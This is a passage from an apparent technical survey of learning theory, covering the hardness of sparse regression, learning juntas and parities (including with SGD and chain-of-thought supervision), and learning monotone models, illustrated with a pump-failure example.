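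The argument starts from a table of random numbers. Either all its columns are independent, or the first column is a sum of k others, some with a minus sign. Nobody knows a fast way to tell these cases apart with far fewer than k² records. A learner for sparse regression could do so by predicting the first column from the rest. If the hidden sum exists, it is a sparse target without noise, so the predictions closely match the column. If the columns are independent, the best weights are all zero and the column is pure noise, so a good learner predicts values near zero. The test uses only the predictions, so the argument also applies to learners that use more features than the target does. This simple version assumes that the learner works without knowing the noise level, but the full proof doesn't need that assumption.

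Buhai and colleagues support their assumption by proving that two broad families of algorithms fail on the starting problem: statistical query algorithms, and algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data. This is weaker evidence than a proof of NP-hardness. Maleki and colleagues describe a tensor estimation problem in p dimensions where the statistical query model predicts that at least p³ samples are needed, but a fast spectral method succeeds with about p². Predictions based on low-degree polynomials have also failed, on problems with special structure that an algorithm could exploit. But stronger evidence may be difficult to get, because Buhai and colleagues note that there seem to be basic obstacles to deriving this kind of hardness from P ≠ NP.

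The true requirement could still be anywhere between k² and d. The tables from Buhai and colleagues can't narrow this range. Their target has k weights of size 1, so the sum in the last row of the table is k, and the Lasso solves them with about k² log d records. There is a similar gap in related problems such as sparse phase retrieval, where the records contain the size of a linear response but not its sign. *Efficient reductions from a Gaussian source with applications to statistical-computational tradeoffs* (2025) derives a k² barrier for that problem from a conjecture about hidden cliques in random graphs.

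### When the relevant features are random

Instead of restricting the table, a learner can rely on a promise about which features matter. Chandrasekaran, Meka and Stavropoulos (2025), in *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports*, allow almost any table but assume that the k relevant features are a random subset of all d. Their weights can still be arbitrary, apart from a limit on the overall size of the predictions. Under this promise, a polynomial-time algorithm reaches prediction error ε with a number of records of order

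σ²k⁴ (log log κ)² log d / (ε²δ)

where δ is the probability that the random subset is a bad one. In this formula κ measures how large a k-sparse model's weights can be when its predictions have size at most 1. Because of the double logarithm, even extremely strong correlations add little to the requirement.

The algorithm changes the features before it runs a version of the Lasso. Suppose a pump has a hundred thermometers that agree to within about a thousandth of a degree, and the target is 1,000 times the difference between the fifth and the eighth. The target's weights are then 1,000 and −1,000, which the Lasso penalizes heavily. The algorithm can instead keep the first thermometer and replace each of the others with 1,000 times its difference from the first. The same target now has weights 1 and −1. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that, in general, a change of this kind leaves only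 a small, identifiable set of features that may need large weights, and the algorithm handles those separately. For most choices of relevant features, the other weights have a small total absolute value.

The result suggests that a case is hard only when the relevant features and the table combine in an unlucky way, as they do on a small scale in the loudness example. Nobody can check from the table whether the promise holds, and the relevant readings in a real pump are hardly a random selection. The factor k⁴ also limits the benefit. With ten relevant features it is 10,000, so the algorithm needs fewer records than least squares only if the table has many more than 10,000 features. The guarantee covers only prediction error, so the model may use far more than k of the original features.

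## Arbitrary rules that depend on few features

A sparse linear model limits both how many features it uses and how they combine. Limiting the number can be enough to make a rule readable, however the features combine. For example, if three yes/no readings determine whether a pump fails, an engineer can print the rule as a table with eight rows, one for each combination of readings. A target function that depends on at most k of its n features is called a k-junta. The junta problem, which Avrim Blum posed in 1994, is to learn such a function without knowing which k features matter.

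Learning these rules takes little data. *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One* (2008) gives the necessary and sufficient number of examples as 2^k + k log n, up to constant factors. Roughly, the 2^k examples fill in the rows of the table and the k log n examples identify the features. With 1,000 readings, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the sample bound for finite classes requires about 275 records when k = 3 and about 7,700 when k = 10.

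The obvious search algorithm tries every set of k features and rejects a set if two records agree on all k features but have different labels. With 1,000 features, there are 166 million sets of three, which a computer can check in about three minutes at a million sets per second. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten, far too many to try. For n features, the search takes about n^k steps, and Servedio reports that nobody knows a faster algorithm that works for every distribution of inputs.

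Finding the smallest set of features that determines the labels is NP-hard when k can grow with the table, by the same set cover argument as for short rule lists. That proof depends on a specially built table, but most research on juntas assumes uniform inputs, where the problem is hard for a different reason.

### Two valves

Suppose a pump fails when exactly one of its two valves is open. This rule is the XOR of two features:

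| Inlet valve | Outlet valve | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| open | open | no |
| open | closed | yes |
| closed | open | yes |
| closed | closed | no |

If all four combinations of valve positions are equally common, half of the pumps with an open inlet valve fail, and so do half of those with a closed one. The same is true of the outlet valve, and of any reading unrelated to failure, such as the colour of the paint. A method that scores features one at a time therefore can't tell the two valves from the 998 irrelevant readings, although together the valves predict every failure.

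A tree with four leaves represents this rule exactly, but a program that grows trees greedily is unlikely to find it. Such a program starts with the question that best separates failed pumps from sound ones. Here every question leaves a failure rate near 50 percent on both sides, so the program picks whichever reading looks best by chance, and the same happens in each half of the table. With 256 records, a path can include about eight questions before the data runs out. The chance that at least one of them is about either valve is roughly 2 percent.

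Testing features in pairs solves this case, since 1,000 readings form only 499,500 pairs, but it fails for some other rules.

### Parity with clean and noisy labels

The parity of k features is their XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Under uniform inputs, the parities of two different sets of features agree on exactly half of all inputs. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that a learner who guesses a wrong set therefore gets no feedback from its accuracy. If the right set has ten features, a guess that includes nine of them is 50 percent accurate, the same as a guess that includes none.

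When the labels are clean, Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for linear equations, finds the features in a parity without guessing. Suppose there are three features, and the unknowns s₁, s₂ and s₃ equal 1 for those in the parity and 0 for the others. A record with readings 1, 1, 0 and label 1 gives the equation s₁ + s₂ = 1, with addition modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The readings 0, 1, 1 with label 1 give s₂ + s₃ = 1, and the readings 1, 1, 1 with label 0 give s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0. Adding the first equation to the last gives s₃ = 1, and then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1. For n features, the method needs slightly more than n records and about n³ steps, or about a billion steps for 1,000 features. It works for a parity of any number of features.

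Wrong labels ruin the method because each elimination step adds equations together and so combines their errors. If 1 percent of the labels are wrong, a learner can still repeatedly draw 1,000 records, solve for the parity, and check the solution on other records. About one draw in 23,000 has no wrong labels. If 10 percent are wrong, only about one draw in 10^46 has none. A number of records proportional to n is still enough to determine the right parity, but the best known algorithm for parities of any size, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, takes time 2^O(n/log n). For sparse parities, which involve only k features, Barak and colleagues report that researchers believe n^Ω(k) steps are unavoidable even at very low noise rates. Several cryptographic schemes rely on this belief.

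### Learning from averages

The difficulty can be proved without any unproved assumption for one large family of algorithms, those that fit Kearns's statistical query model. In this model, the learner specifies a yes/no property of a labelled record and a tolerance τ, and receives only the proportion of records with that property, to within τ. Elimination for "and" rules, greedy tree growing and most other standard methods have versions that work this way. Gaussian elimination doesn't, because it depends on the exact label of each record.

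Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio (2003), in *Learning Juntas*, apply a bound by Bshouty and Feldman to this model. A learner that makes q queries with tolerance τ can learn every k-junta under uniform inputs only if

q/τ² ≥ C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of sets of k features. Either q or 1/τ² must then be at least the square root of C(n,k), which is n^Ω(k) when k is much smaller than n.

The reason is that parities are uncorrelated with each other. The correlation of two yes/no functions ranges from −1 (they always disagree) through 0 (they agree half the time) to 1 (they always agree). For any function, the squares of its correlations with all parities add up to at most 1, so it can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² of them. If the target is any other parity, the reply that random labels would produce is accurate to within τ, so a query can rule out at most 1/τ² parities. With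 n = 1,000, k = 10 and τ = 0.001, a precision that takes roughly a million records, each query excludes at most a million of the 2.6 × 10^23 candidates.

This bound holds even if the learner can output a richer form of model. A hypothesis that is right on 75 percent of inputs has a correlation of 1/2 with the target, and no function has that much correlation with more than four parities. To predict that well, the learner must therefore have narrowed the candidates down to at most four, whatever form its output takes. So, unlike with three "and" rules, giving up on a readable model doesn't make learning easier.

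### Faster than trying every set

Mossel and colleagues found the first algorithm to lower the exponent of the n^k search by a constant factor, for uniform inputs and clean labels. They first show that a method for finding one relevant feature is enough to learn the whole rule. The learner can split the records by that feature and search each part for another, until the label is constant in every part. This multiplies the work only by a factor that depends on 2^k.

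To find a relevant feature, the algorithm runs two searches. A correlation search compares the label with the parity of every small set of features, and any non-zero correlation means that all the features in the set matter. An algebraic search treats every product of a few features as a new feature and uses Gaussian elimination to find an XOR of these products that matches the labels. The correlation search fails when the label is a parity, but the algebraic search is then easy because the label is already an XOR of single features. If the label is an "and" of k features, the XOR must include the product of all k, but the correlation search works because each feature correlates with the label.

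The main theorem is that at least one of the two searches works on every junta. If a junta equals 1 on exactly half of its inputs and has no correlation with the parity of any set of fewer than t features, with t below k, then it is an XOR of products of at most k − t features. If a junta isn't constant and equals 1 on more or less than half of its inputs, it correlates with the parity of some set of at most 2k/3 features. Elimination on N derived features takes about N^ω steps, where ω is the exponent for multiplying matrices. Choosing t to balance the two searches gives a running time of about n^(ωk/(ω+1)), or n^(0.704k) with the value of ω known in 2003.

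In 2012, Gregory Valiant's *Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas* lowered this to n^(0.6k). It also gave an algorithm for sparse parities and juntas with noisy labels that takes about n^(0.8k) steps. Such a saving is possible because the unknown parity can be split into two halves of k/2 features. Computing the parity of every set of k/2 features on each record gives about n^(k/2) columns. The columns for the two correct halves combine to give the label, apart from noise, so the task is to find that correlated pair. Comparing all the pairs would again take n^k steps. Valiant adds random groups of columns together, so that far fewer comparisons reveal which groups contain the pair, and then searches inside those groups.

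Ignoring the other factors, when n = 1,000 and k = 10, n^k is 10^30, Mossel and colleagues' bound is about 10^21 and Valiant's is 10^18. Both bounds assume matrix multiplication methods too cumbersome for practical use. With ordinary multiplication, where ω = 3, both formulas give n^(0.75k), and Valiant's formula for noisy labels gives no saving over n^k. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) still lists n^(0.6k) as the record and calls it "only moderately faster than brute-force".

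### The barrier for trees and rule sets

Juntas also explain why learners for small trees and rule sets are slow under uniform inputs unless they can make queries. A tree that tests all k relevant features on every path represents any k-junta with 2^k leaves. *A Survey of Quantum Learning Theory* (2017) describes the same conversion for DNF formulas, with one "and" rule for each row of the junta's table that has the value 1. When k = log₂ n, both sizes are at most n. A learner that runs in time polynomial in n and the size of the tree or rule set would therefore learn every junta on log₂ n features in polynomial time, but the fastest known method for learning these juntas takes time about n^(0.6 log n).

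Conversely, a tree with s leaves tests fewer than s features, so it is itself a junta. Under uniform inputs, a set of s rules agrees with some junta on about s log(s/ε) features for all but a fraction ε of inputs, because long rules rarely apply and can be ignored. Mossel and colleagues conclude that, once size grows with n at all, learning trees or rule sets in polynomial time is equivalent to learning juntas in polynomial time. Valiant cites a reduction by Feldman and colleagues from all of these problems to noisy sparse parity, so a fast algorithm for noisy sparse parity would solve them too.

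### Uneven data and queries

Most juntas, unlike parity, have relevant features that individually correlate with the label. If someone fills in the table of a ten-feature junta by tossing coins, each feature has only about a 2.5 percent chance of showing no correlation. In monotone juntas, whose value never falls when a feature rises, each relevant feature can always be detected on its own.

The inputs also have to be precisely balanced. Suppose that each valve is open on 60 percent of the pumps, independently of the other. A pump with an open inlet valve fails when its outlet valve is closed, which happens 40 percent of the time, while a pump with a closed inlet valve fails 60 percent of the time. This 20-point difference makes it easy to detect that the inlet valve matters. Mossel and colleagues show that if the features are independent, then for almost every choice of their individual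 probabilities, every relevant feature of every junta correlates with the label.

The correlation can still be too small to use. For a parity of k features that are each 1 with probability 0.6, the difference in failure rates is 0.2^(k−1). This is 4 points for k = 3 but about 5 × 10^(−7) for k = 10, which would take trillions of records to detect. With uneven inputs, the computation required grows as c^k instead of n^k, where c depends on how uneven the inputs are. This is polynomial in n when k is about log n. Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach used this effect to prove that ID3, a standard greedy tree learner, learns juntas when the features are independent and their probabilities have been shifted slightly at random.

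Real readings are rarely independent, and dependence causes a different problem. If hot pumps fail and are also loud, loudness correlates with failure without affecting it. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (Chandrasekaran and Klivans, 2025) handles this for data in which a graph describes the dependencies, and each reading is independent of all the others once its neighbours in the graph are known. Its algorithm compares a reading with the label only among records that agree on all of that reading's neighbours. An irrelevant reading then shows no correlation, just as loudness is uncorrelated with failure among pumps that are all hot. A relevant reading almost certainly shows some, provided that each feature's own tendency to be 1 has been shifted by a small random amount.

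The method takes polynomial time when k and the number of neighbours per reading are at most proportional to log n. It doesn't need the graph in advance, because existing algorithms can recover it from unlabelled records. Chandrasekaran and Klivans call the lower bound for juntas "extremely brittle". That is fair for small k, but the number of records needed still grows exponentially with both k and the number of neighbours.

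The difficulty disappears if the learner can query the label of any input it chooses. It takes one failed pump and one sound pump, sets half of the failed pump's differing readings to the sound pump's values, and queries the label of the result. The label determines which half to search next, and after about ten queries for 1,000 readings, the learner has found a single reading that flips the label. Repeating this search for each setting of the features already found takes time polynomial in n and 2^k.

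### Gradient training

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of examples, in the direction that reduces the average error. Because this direction is an average over examples, the limits on statistical queries apply to gradient training of any network architecture when the averages contain a constant amount of noise.

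In 2022 Barak and colleagues tested how close SGD comes to that limit. They trained 15 kinds of small network on parities of 2, 3 or 4 features out of 10, 20 or 30. Every kind learned every parity perfectly within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of 25 random trials, for at least one of the four learning rates tested. The number of steps grew roughly as n^O(k), although nothing in the networks favoured rules with few features. In most runs the error stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then fell suddenly.

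Barak and colleagues attribute the eventual success of a run like this to the average gradient, which is slightly different for the relevant features from the start. Training slowly amplifies this difference before the error visibly improves. Blind search could also produce such a run, but it would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million trials did. Because the gradient difference is tiny, Barak and colleagues' proof for ordinary two-layer networks needs batches of n^O(k) examples, which is consistent with the lower bound. The networks in the experiments were small, and training time grew more steeply on larger problems.

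*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) proposed a measure called the leap to identify which targets are easier to learn than parity. Each feature is +1 or −1, and the target is written as a weighted sum of products of features. The leap is the largest number of new features that any product introduces when the products are ordered to introduce new features as gradually as possible. A repair cost of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1, because each product adds one new feature. The single product x₁x₂x₃, which is a parity, has leap 3.

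Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD needs time of about n^max(leap, 2), ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 features, that is about a million for the sum and a billion for the product alone, although both depend on the same three features. They proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs, under technical assumptions about training. In their analysis, the network finds the features in stages, with a plateau before each.

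### Supplying the intermediate steps

More recent work gives the learner the intermediate steps that parity lacks. In a language model, these steps are the chain of thought, the text that the model produces before its answer. In *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026), a parity of eight features becomes a tree of seven XORs, in which four combine the features in pairs, two combine those results, and the last gives the answer. Training provides the correct value of each XOR. Each one combines two values that are already available, so at the first level the learner chooses among 499,500 pairs of features rather than 2.4 × 10^19 sets of eight.

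Intermediate steps are not needed when the labels are clean, because Gaussian elimination can learn the parity from the final labels alone. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) therefore studies chains in which every step can be wrong. Each step XORs one more feature into a running total, and errors carry forward. If each step has a 1 percent chance of an error, the final label after 100 steps is wrong about 43 percent of the time. Learning from the final labels alone appears to be intractable when the parity involves a constant fraction of the features. But the XOR of two neighbouring steps still equals a single feature in 99 percent of records, so a learner that sees the whole chain can identify the features one by one.

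Learning also takes fewer examples when training reveals only some of the relevant features. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) considers a parity of three features in which training reveals one. This leaves a parity of two, which reduces the number of examples gradient-based learners need from order n² to about n. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) shows that the steps also carry over from one parity to another. Its bound requires about 14,000 training tasks to cover all 2.6 × 10^23 parities of ten features out of 1,000, as long as each task comes with its steps.

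All of this assumes that somebody can supply the intermediate steps. A person who can write them down for a parity already knows which features matter, and so has done most of the search for the learner. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) relaxes the assumption somewhat. It trains the model without labels for the intermediate results, on a series of targets that are each the parity of one more feature than the last, so that the model can reuse what it computed for the previous target. In experiments on parities of a subset of the features, the method does much better than a curriculum that only orders the data. But somebody still has to provide the series of easier targets, and the paper's theory covers the parity of all the features, where there is no subset to find. The learning bounds in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026), which are much better with intermediate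 steps than without, also concern the parity of all the features.

A model that learns a rule through intermediate steps can later stop showing them. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trains a model on every intermediate value in the parity tree, then removes them from the training data level by level until the model gives the answer directly. The trained model computes the parity in its hidden layers, so an engineer can no longer read the steps.

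## Monotone models

A model is monotone if its output never falls when any of its inputs rises. For yes/no readings, changing a "no" to a "yes" may turn a predicted non-failure into a predicted failure, but never the reverse. In symbols, f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever no reading in x exceeds the same reading in y. If a "yes" makes a pump less likely to fail, as with "serviced", the engineer can fit the definition by recording the opposite, "unserviced". She has to know beforehand whether each reading raises or lowers the risk of failure, but not by how much.

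A lender may want a monotone credit model because a score that improves after a missed payment would be impossible to defend to a customer. In medicine, the constraint also guards against misleading records. Doctors treat patients with a known danger sign more intensively, so past records may show that these patients die less often than others. A model fitted to those records can learn that the sign is protective unless it is constrained to be monotone.

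Monotonicity, unlike a cap on rules, leaves or weights, does not limit a model's size. A monotone model can be far too large to read, but its user still knows which way each input pushes the prediction.

### Negations as extra columns

If the inputs can have any distribution, the promise of a monotone target doesn't make DNF formulas easier to learn. Servedio credits the proof to Kearns, Li, Pitt and Valiant, who replace every negated feature with a new feature. Suppose a pump fails if it is "hot and not serviced" or "noisy and not hot". This target isn't monotone, because heating a noisy, serviced pump turns a failure into a non-failure. Now add the columns "cold", "unserviced" and "quiet", each the opposite of an existing one:

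| Pump | Hot | Cold | Serviced | Unserviced | Noisy | Quiet | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| W | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |

The same target becomes "hot and unserviced" or "noisy and cold", which has no negations and is therefore monotone. Pump W is pump V after heating, but its row is not higher than V's, because "hot" has changed from 0 to 1 and "cold" from 1 to 0. Every row of the wider table contains exactly three 1s, so no row is above another, and monotonicity does not constrain their labels.

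A learner for monotone DNF formulas can therefore learn any DNF formula. It runs on the wider table, and anyone who applies its hypothesis to a new example must first fill in the extra columns. The number of rules stays the same and the number of features only doubles, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the monotone case would give a polynomial-time algorithm for the general case, which nobody has found.

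Proper learning is no easier for monotone models. The colouring proof for three "and" rules uses only rules without negations, so it also shows that finding three monotone rules is NP-hard. Servedio notes that the lower bound for learning trees from random examples also has a monotone version.

Like the earlier trick of copying columns, the conversion fails under uniform inputs, where "hot" and "cold" would be independent. It also fails with queries, because the learner could ask about a pump that is both hot and cold, for which the original target is undefined. The promise does help in both settings.

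### Correlation and influence

Suppose all combinations of readings are equally likely. A reading's influence here is the probability that flipping it changes the target's value. This is twice the influence defined in the analysis of trees, which redrew the reading at random, and it makes the next argument simpler.

Each cold pump has a counterpart that is hot but otherwise identical. If the target is monotone, the two either have the same label or only the hot one fails. The failure rate among hot pumps minus the rate among cold pumps is therefore the share of pairs whose labels differ, which is the influence of "hot". Under uniform inputs, this difference also equals the correlation between "hot" and the label. The XOR of two valves is not monotone. Switching one valve always changes the label, but the direction depends on the other valve, so the changes cancel and the correlation is zero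 although the influence is 1.

In a monotone junta on five features, each relevant feature must change the label for at least one of the 16 combinations of the other four, so its correlation with the label is at least 1/16. The correlation is exactly 1/16 for the "and" of five readings, because a pump with a given one of those readings fails one time in 16 and a pump without it never fails. With 1,000 readings, about 22,000 records are enough to estimate every correlation to within 1/32 with 95 percent confidence. This is accurate enough to separate the five relevant readings from the rest, whose true correlation is zero. The computation takes about 22 million steps, while a brute-force search would have to check 8 × 10^12 sets of five.

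### Larger monotone targets

Some relevant features of a larger target can have so little influence that a learner can't expect to find them all. O'Donnell and Servedio show in *Learning Monotone Decision Trees in Polynomial Time* that a learner doesn't need to find every relevant feature when the target is monotone. Under uniform inputs, the influences of all the features on an s-leaf tree can total as much as log₂ s, as they do for a parity. If the tree computes a monotone function, the total is at most √(log₂ s), which for 1,024 leaves is about 3.2 instead of 10.

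The proof represents "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, for both the readings and the label. Each influence is then the correlation between a reading and the label, so the influences add up to the average of the label times the sum of all readings. Readings that the tree doesn't test on an input's path are still random once the leaf is known, so they contribute zero on average. The sum of the influences is therefore at most the average gap between the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers on the path. Because the answers behave like coin tosses, the average squared gap equals the average number of questions, which is at most log₂ s. The average gap, and therefore the sum of the influences, is at most √(log₂ s).

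The learner keeps the readings whose correlation with the label exceeds a threshold. A theorem by Friedgut implies that a function with low total influence is close to a weighted sum of parities, each involving only a few of its influential readings. The learner estimates the label's correlation with each such parity, uses the estimates as weights, and predicts the sign of the sum. The first step relies on monotonicity, because an influential reading of a non-monotone target may have no correlation with the label.

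The running time is polynomial in n and s^(1/ε²). For any fixed ε, this is polynomial in the tree size s, but at ε = 0.1 the exponent is of order 100. The hypothesis isn't a tree and needn't be monotone. The almost-polynomial-time algorithm of Blanc and colleagues does produce a tree, and it also works from random examples when the target is monotone.

Monotone rule sets are harder. *On Learning Monotone DNF Under Product Distributions* (Servedio, 2001) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for up to 2^O(√log n) rules, which is more than any power of log n but less than any power of n. *Learning random monotone DNF* solves an average-case version, in which the formula is random.

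In 1996, Bshouty and Tamon gave an algorithm that learns monotone functions of any size in time 2^Õ(√n/ε). A monotone function on n readings has total influence at most about 0.8√n, which majority vote reaches, so the learner can leave out parities of many readings because they contribute little. This saves time only when n is large. With 100 readings and ε = 0.1, the standard analysis still requires parities of up to 80 readings. Black (2023) therefore writes the exponent in *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Sample-Based Testing and Learning of k-Monotone Functions* as the smaller of √n/ε and n, up to logarithmic factors.

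Blais and colleagues proved a lower bound of 2^Ω̃(√n) queries, which nearly matches this algorithm. The bound holds however much computation the learner uses. A polynomial-time learner can reach accuracy 1/2 + Ω(1/√n) on every monotone function. Blum, Burch and Langford proved that no such learner can guarantee accuracy above 1/2 + O(log n/√n), even with queries.

Their hard functions are too complicated for any small formula or circuit to compute. *Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Monotone Functions* (Dachman-Soled, Lee and colleagues, 2009) shows that small monotone circuits, which are networks of "and" and "or" gates, are no easier to learn if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography assumes they exist.

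The construction begins with a function that is 0 if fewer than half of the readings are "yes", 1 if more than half are, and pseudorandom if exactly half are. The pseudorandom values can't violate monotonicity, because two different inputs with the same number of "yes" readings each have a "yes" where the other has a "no". With 100 readings, about 8 percent of inputs have exactly 50 "yes" readings, so a learner that guesses only on those is still about 96 percent accurate. Dachman-Soled and colleagues therefore combine many copies of the function, so that small errors on the copies become large errors on the whole. The proofs for trees combined copies with XOR, but XOR isn't monotone, so this construction uses a monotone combining function that is very sensitive to errors in its inputs.

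The result is a family of small monotone circuits for which no polynomial-time learner reaches accuracy 1/2 + 1/n^(1/2−c), for any constant c > 0, even when inputs are uniformly distributed and the learner can make queries. Accuracy 1/2 + Ω(1/√n) is always possible for monotone targets, but monotonicity guarantees almost no accuracy beyond that unless the target is also simple in some other way.

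### Finding rules by queries

A monotone DNF formula with few rules is simple enough, if the learner can make queries. Angluin adapted an algorithm of Valiant's that finds the rules one at a time:

1. Start with no rules, which means predicting that no pump fails.
2. Draw random records until one shows a failed pump that no rule covers. If a long enough run of records contains none, stop and output the rules.
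3. Change the pump's "yes" readings to "no" one at a time, and query after each change whether the altered pump would fail. Keep the change if it would, and undo it if it wouldn't.
4. Add the "and" of the remaining "yes" readings as a new rule, and return to step 2.

Suppose a pump fails if it is "hot and unserviced", "noisy and old", or "leaking", and the first record shows a failed pump with every reading "yes" except "leaking". Step 3 then goes as follows:

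| Reading changed to "no" | "Yes" readings left | Would it fail? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | unserviced, noisy, old | yes | keep the change |
| Unserviced | noisy, old | yes | keep the change |
| Noisy | old | no | undo |
| Old | noisy | no | undo |

The new rule is "noisy and old". In general, the pump at the end of step 3 satisfies some rule of the target. If it had a "yes" reading outside that rule, changing the reading to "no" would have left a pump that still fails, and the algorithm would have kept the change. So the remaining "yes" readings are exactly the conditions of one rule of the target. That rule is new because no earlier rule covered the pump at the start, and changing readings to "no" can't make a rule without negations apply.

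The learner uses at most one query per reading to find each rule, so with 20 readings and three rules it makes at most 60 queries. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it can stop after 44 records in a row without an uncovered failure, so it needs at most about 180 records in total. It outputs no more rules than the smallest set that describes the target.

The algorithm does not work for targets with negations. If a pump fails when exactly one of two valves is open, step 3 can produce the rule "inlet valve open", which raises a false alarm whenever both are open. Feldman's theorem rules out any efficient replacement that outputs a rule set for every DNF target. For a monotone model, the same downward walk also gives a short reason for any single positive prediction.

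### Fitting with the fewest errors

So far the target has been monotone. A lender or hospital usually has a different problem, in which the records don't follow a monotone pattern exactly but the model must. For "and" rules, finding the hypothesis with the fewest errors is NP-hard. For monotone functions a polynomial-time algorithm exists, as five pumps show:

| Pump | Hot | Noisy | Old | Failed |
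|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Pump 1 failed and pump 3 did not, although pump 3 has all of pump 1's "yes" readings and one more. Any monotone model is wrong about at least one of them. The same is true of pumps 2 and 4, so every monotone model makes at least two errors. The model "if hot, failure" makes exactly two errors.

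In general, the best fit corresponds to a minimum cut in a network. The network has a source, a sink and one node for each pump. A link of capacity 1 runs from the source to each failed pump, and another from each sound pump to the sink. A link of unlimited capacity runs from each pump to every pump whose readings are all at least as high. A cut divides the nodes between the source's side and the sink's side, and its capacity is the total capacity of the links from the source's side to the sink's side.

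The pumps on the source's side of a cut are those predicted to fail. Each wrong prediction then cuts one link of capacity 1. The minimum cut never includes a link of unlimited capacity, so if one pump is on the source's side, so is every pump whose readings are all at least as high. The minimum cut therefore gives the monotone labelling with the fewest errors, and standard algorithms find it in polynomial time. The finished model predicts failure for a new pump if its readings are all at least as high as those of some recorded pump on the source's side.

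The class of monotone functions is hard to learn because it is so large. Its VC dimension is C(n, n/2) for even n. Monotone functions can label the inputs with exactly n/2 "yes" readings in every possible way, since none of these inputs is above another. They can't do this for any larger set, because by Sperner's theorem a larger set must contain one input that is above another, and a monotone function can't label the higher one 0 and the lower one 1.

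For n = 20, the VC dimension is 184,756, more than a sixth of the number of possible inputs. A distribution-free learner needs a number of records at least proportional to this, regardless of its computing speed or the form of its output. Fitting is easy here, and the obstacle is the amount of data needed, whereas with three "and" rules it was computation.

With too few records, the fit is uninformative. If each record has 100 independent, uniformly distributed readings from one pump, a million records probably don't include a single pair in which one pump is higher than the other on every reading. A monotone function can then fit any labels perfectly, including random ones.

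Monotonicity is a more useful constraint when there are few readings or when it is combined with a smaller class. With six readings, the VC dimension of the monotone functions is only 20. Linear thresholds with non-negative weights are monotone, and as a class they have VC dimension at most n + 1. If such a threshold fits the table, linear programming finds one in polynomial time, because each restriction on a weight adds one linear inequality.

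### Repairing a hypothesis

Under uniform inputs, Bshouty and Tamon's algorithm needs far fewer records than a bound based on the VC dimension, but its hypothesis is the sign of a polynomial and may not be monotone. A model that is 99 percent accurate could still lower some applicants' predicted risk after a missed payment. One could compute the model's value on all 2^n inputs and solve a linear program to find the closest monotone function, but this takes 2^Ω(n) time. *Properly learning monotone functions via local correction* (Lange, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) gives the first proper learner that avoids this running time.

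Their method repairs the hypothesis by swapping the labels of two inputs whenever the lower one has the label 1 and the higher one has the label 0. A swap never takes the hypothesis further from a monotone target. If the target gives both inputs the same label, the hypothesis is wrong about exactly one of them before and after the swap. If the target gives them different labels, the swap corrects both.

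Lange and colleagues compute the repaired label only for the input being asked about, because carrying out every swap would again involve all 2^n inputs. To do this, they examine a limited neighbourhood of inputs in a way that keeps all the answers consistent. The swaps happen in rounds, and each round multiplies the running time. They swap only pairs that are far apart, which halves the greatest distance between conflicting inputs in every round, so about log n rounds are enough. Swapping arbitrary pairs could take about √n rounds, which is too many. The algorithm runs in time 2^Õ(√n/ε), close to the running time of Bshouty and Tamon's algorithm.

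This learner is proper because its hypothesis is guaranteed to be monotone, but nobody could read the hypothesis, which is a program that may need 2^Õ(√n/ε) steps to make a single prediction.

When no monotone function fits the labels perfectly, the 2022 method guarantees an error of at most 3·opt + ε, where opt is the error of the best monotone function. If opt is 10 percent, this bound is slightly over 30 percent. Even a perfect repair step couldn't lower the bound below 2·opt + ε, because the first hypothesis can be opt away from the labels, and the nearest monotone function can be another opt away from that hypothesis.

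*Agnostic proper learning of monotone functions* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2023) achieves error opt + ε in time 2^Õ(√n/ε) by enforcing monotonicity before rounding. The learner searches for a polynomial that predicts the labels well and is close to some monotone function. Both conditions are convex, so it can use the ellipsoid method. If a candidate is far from monotone, it violates the order on many separate pairs of inputs, and the learner uses those pairs to exclude the candidate and others like it. The learner then repairs the polynomial's values to make them monotone and rounds them to 0 or 1.

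A proper learner can also test whether an existing model is monotone. The tester learns a monotone hypothesis from the model's outputs and checks how often the two disagree on fresh inputs. The learner must be proper because agreement with a non-monotone hypothesis wouldn't show that the model is close to monotone. When inputs are uniformly distributed, faster tests need only about √n queries to distinguish a monotone function from one that is far from monotone.

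With an arbitrary distribution, testing for monotonicity takes 2^Θ(n) queries, and checking that the inputs are uniform takes 2^Θ(n) samples. *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets a tester abstain when the inputs don't look uniform, as long as its probability of giving a wrong answer is always small. For testers that choose all their queries in advance, the paper gives an upper bound of 2^Õ(√n) and a lower bound of 2^Ω̃(n^(1/4)) on the complexity. The √n complexity under uniform inputs thus depends on an assumption that the user can't check efficiently.

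## Exact search for simple models on real data

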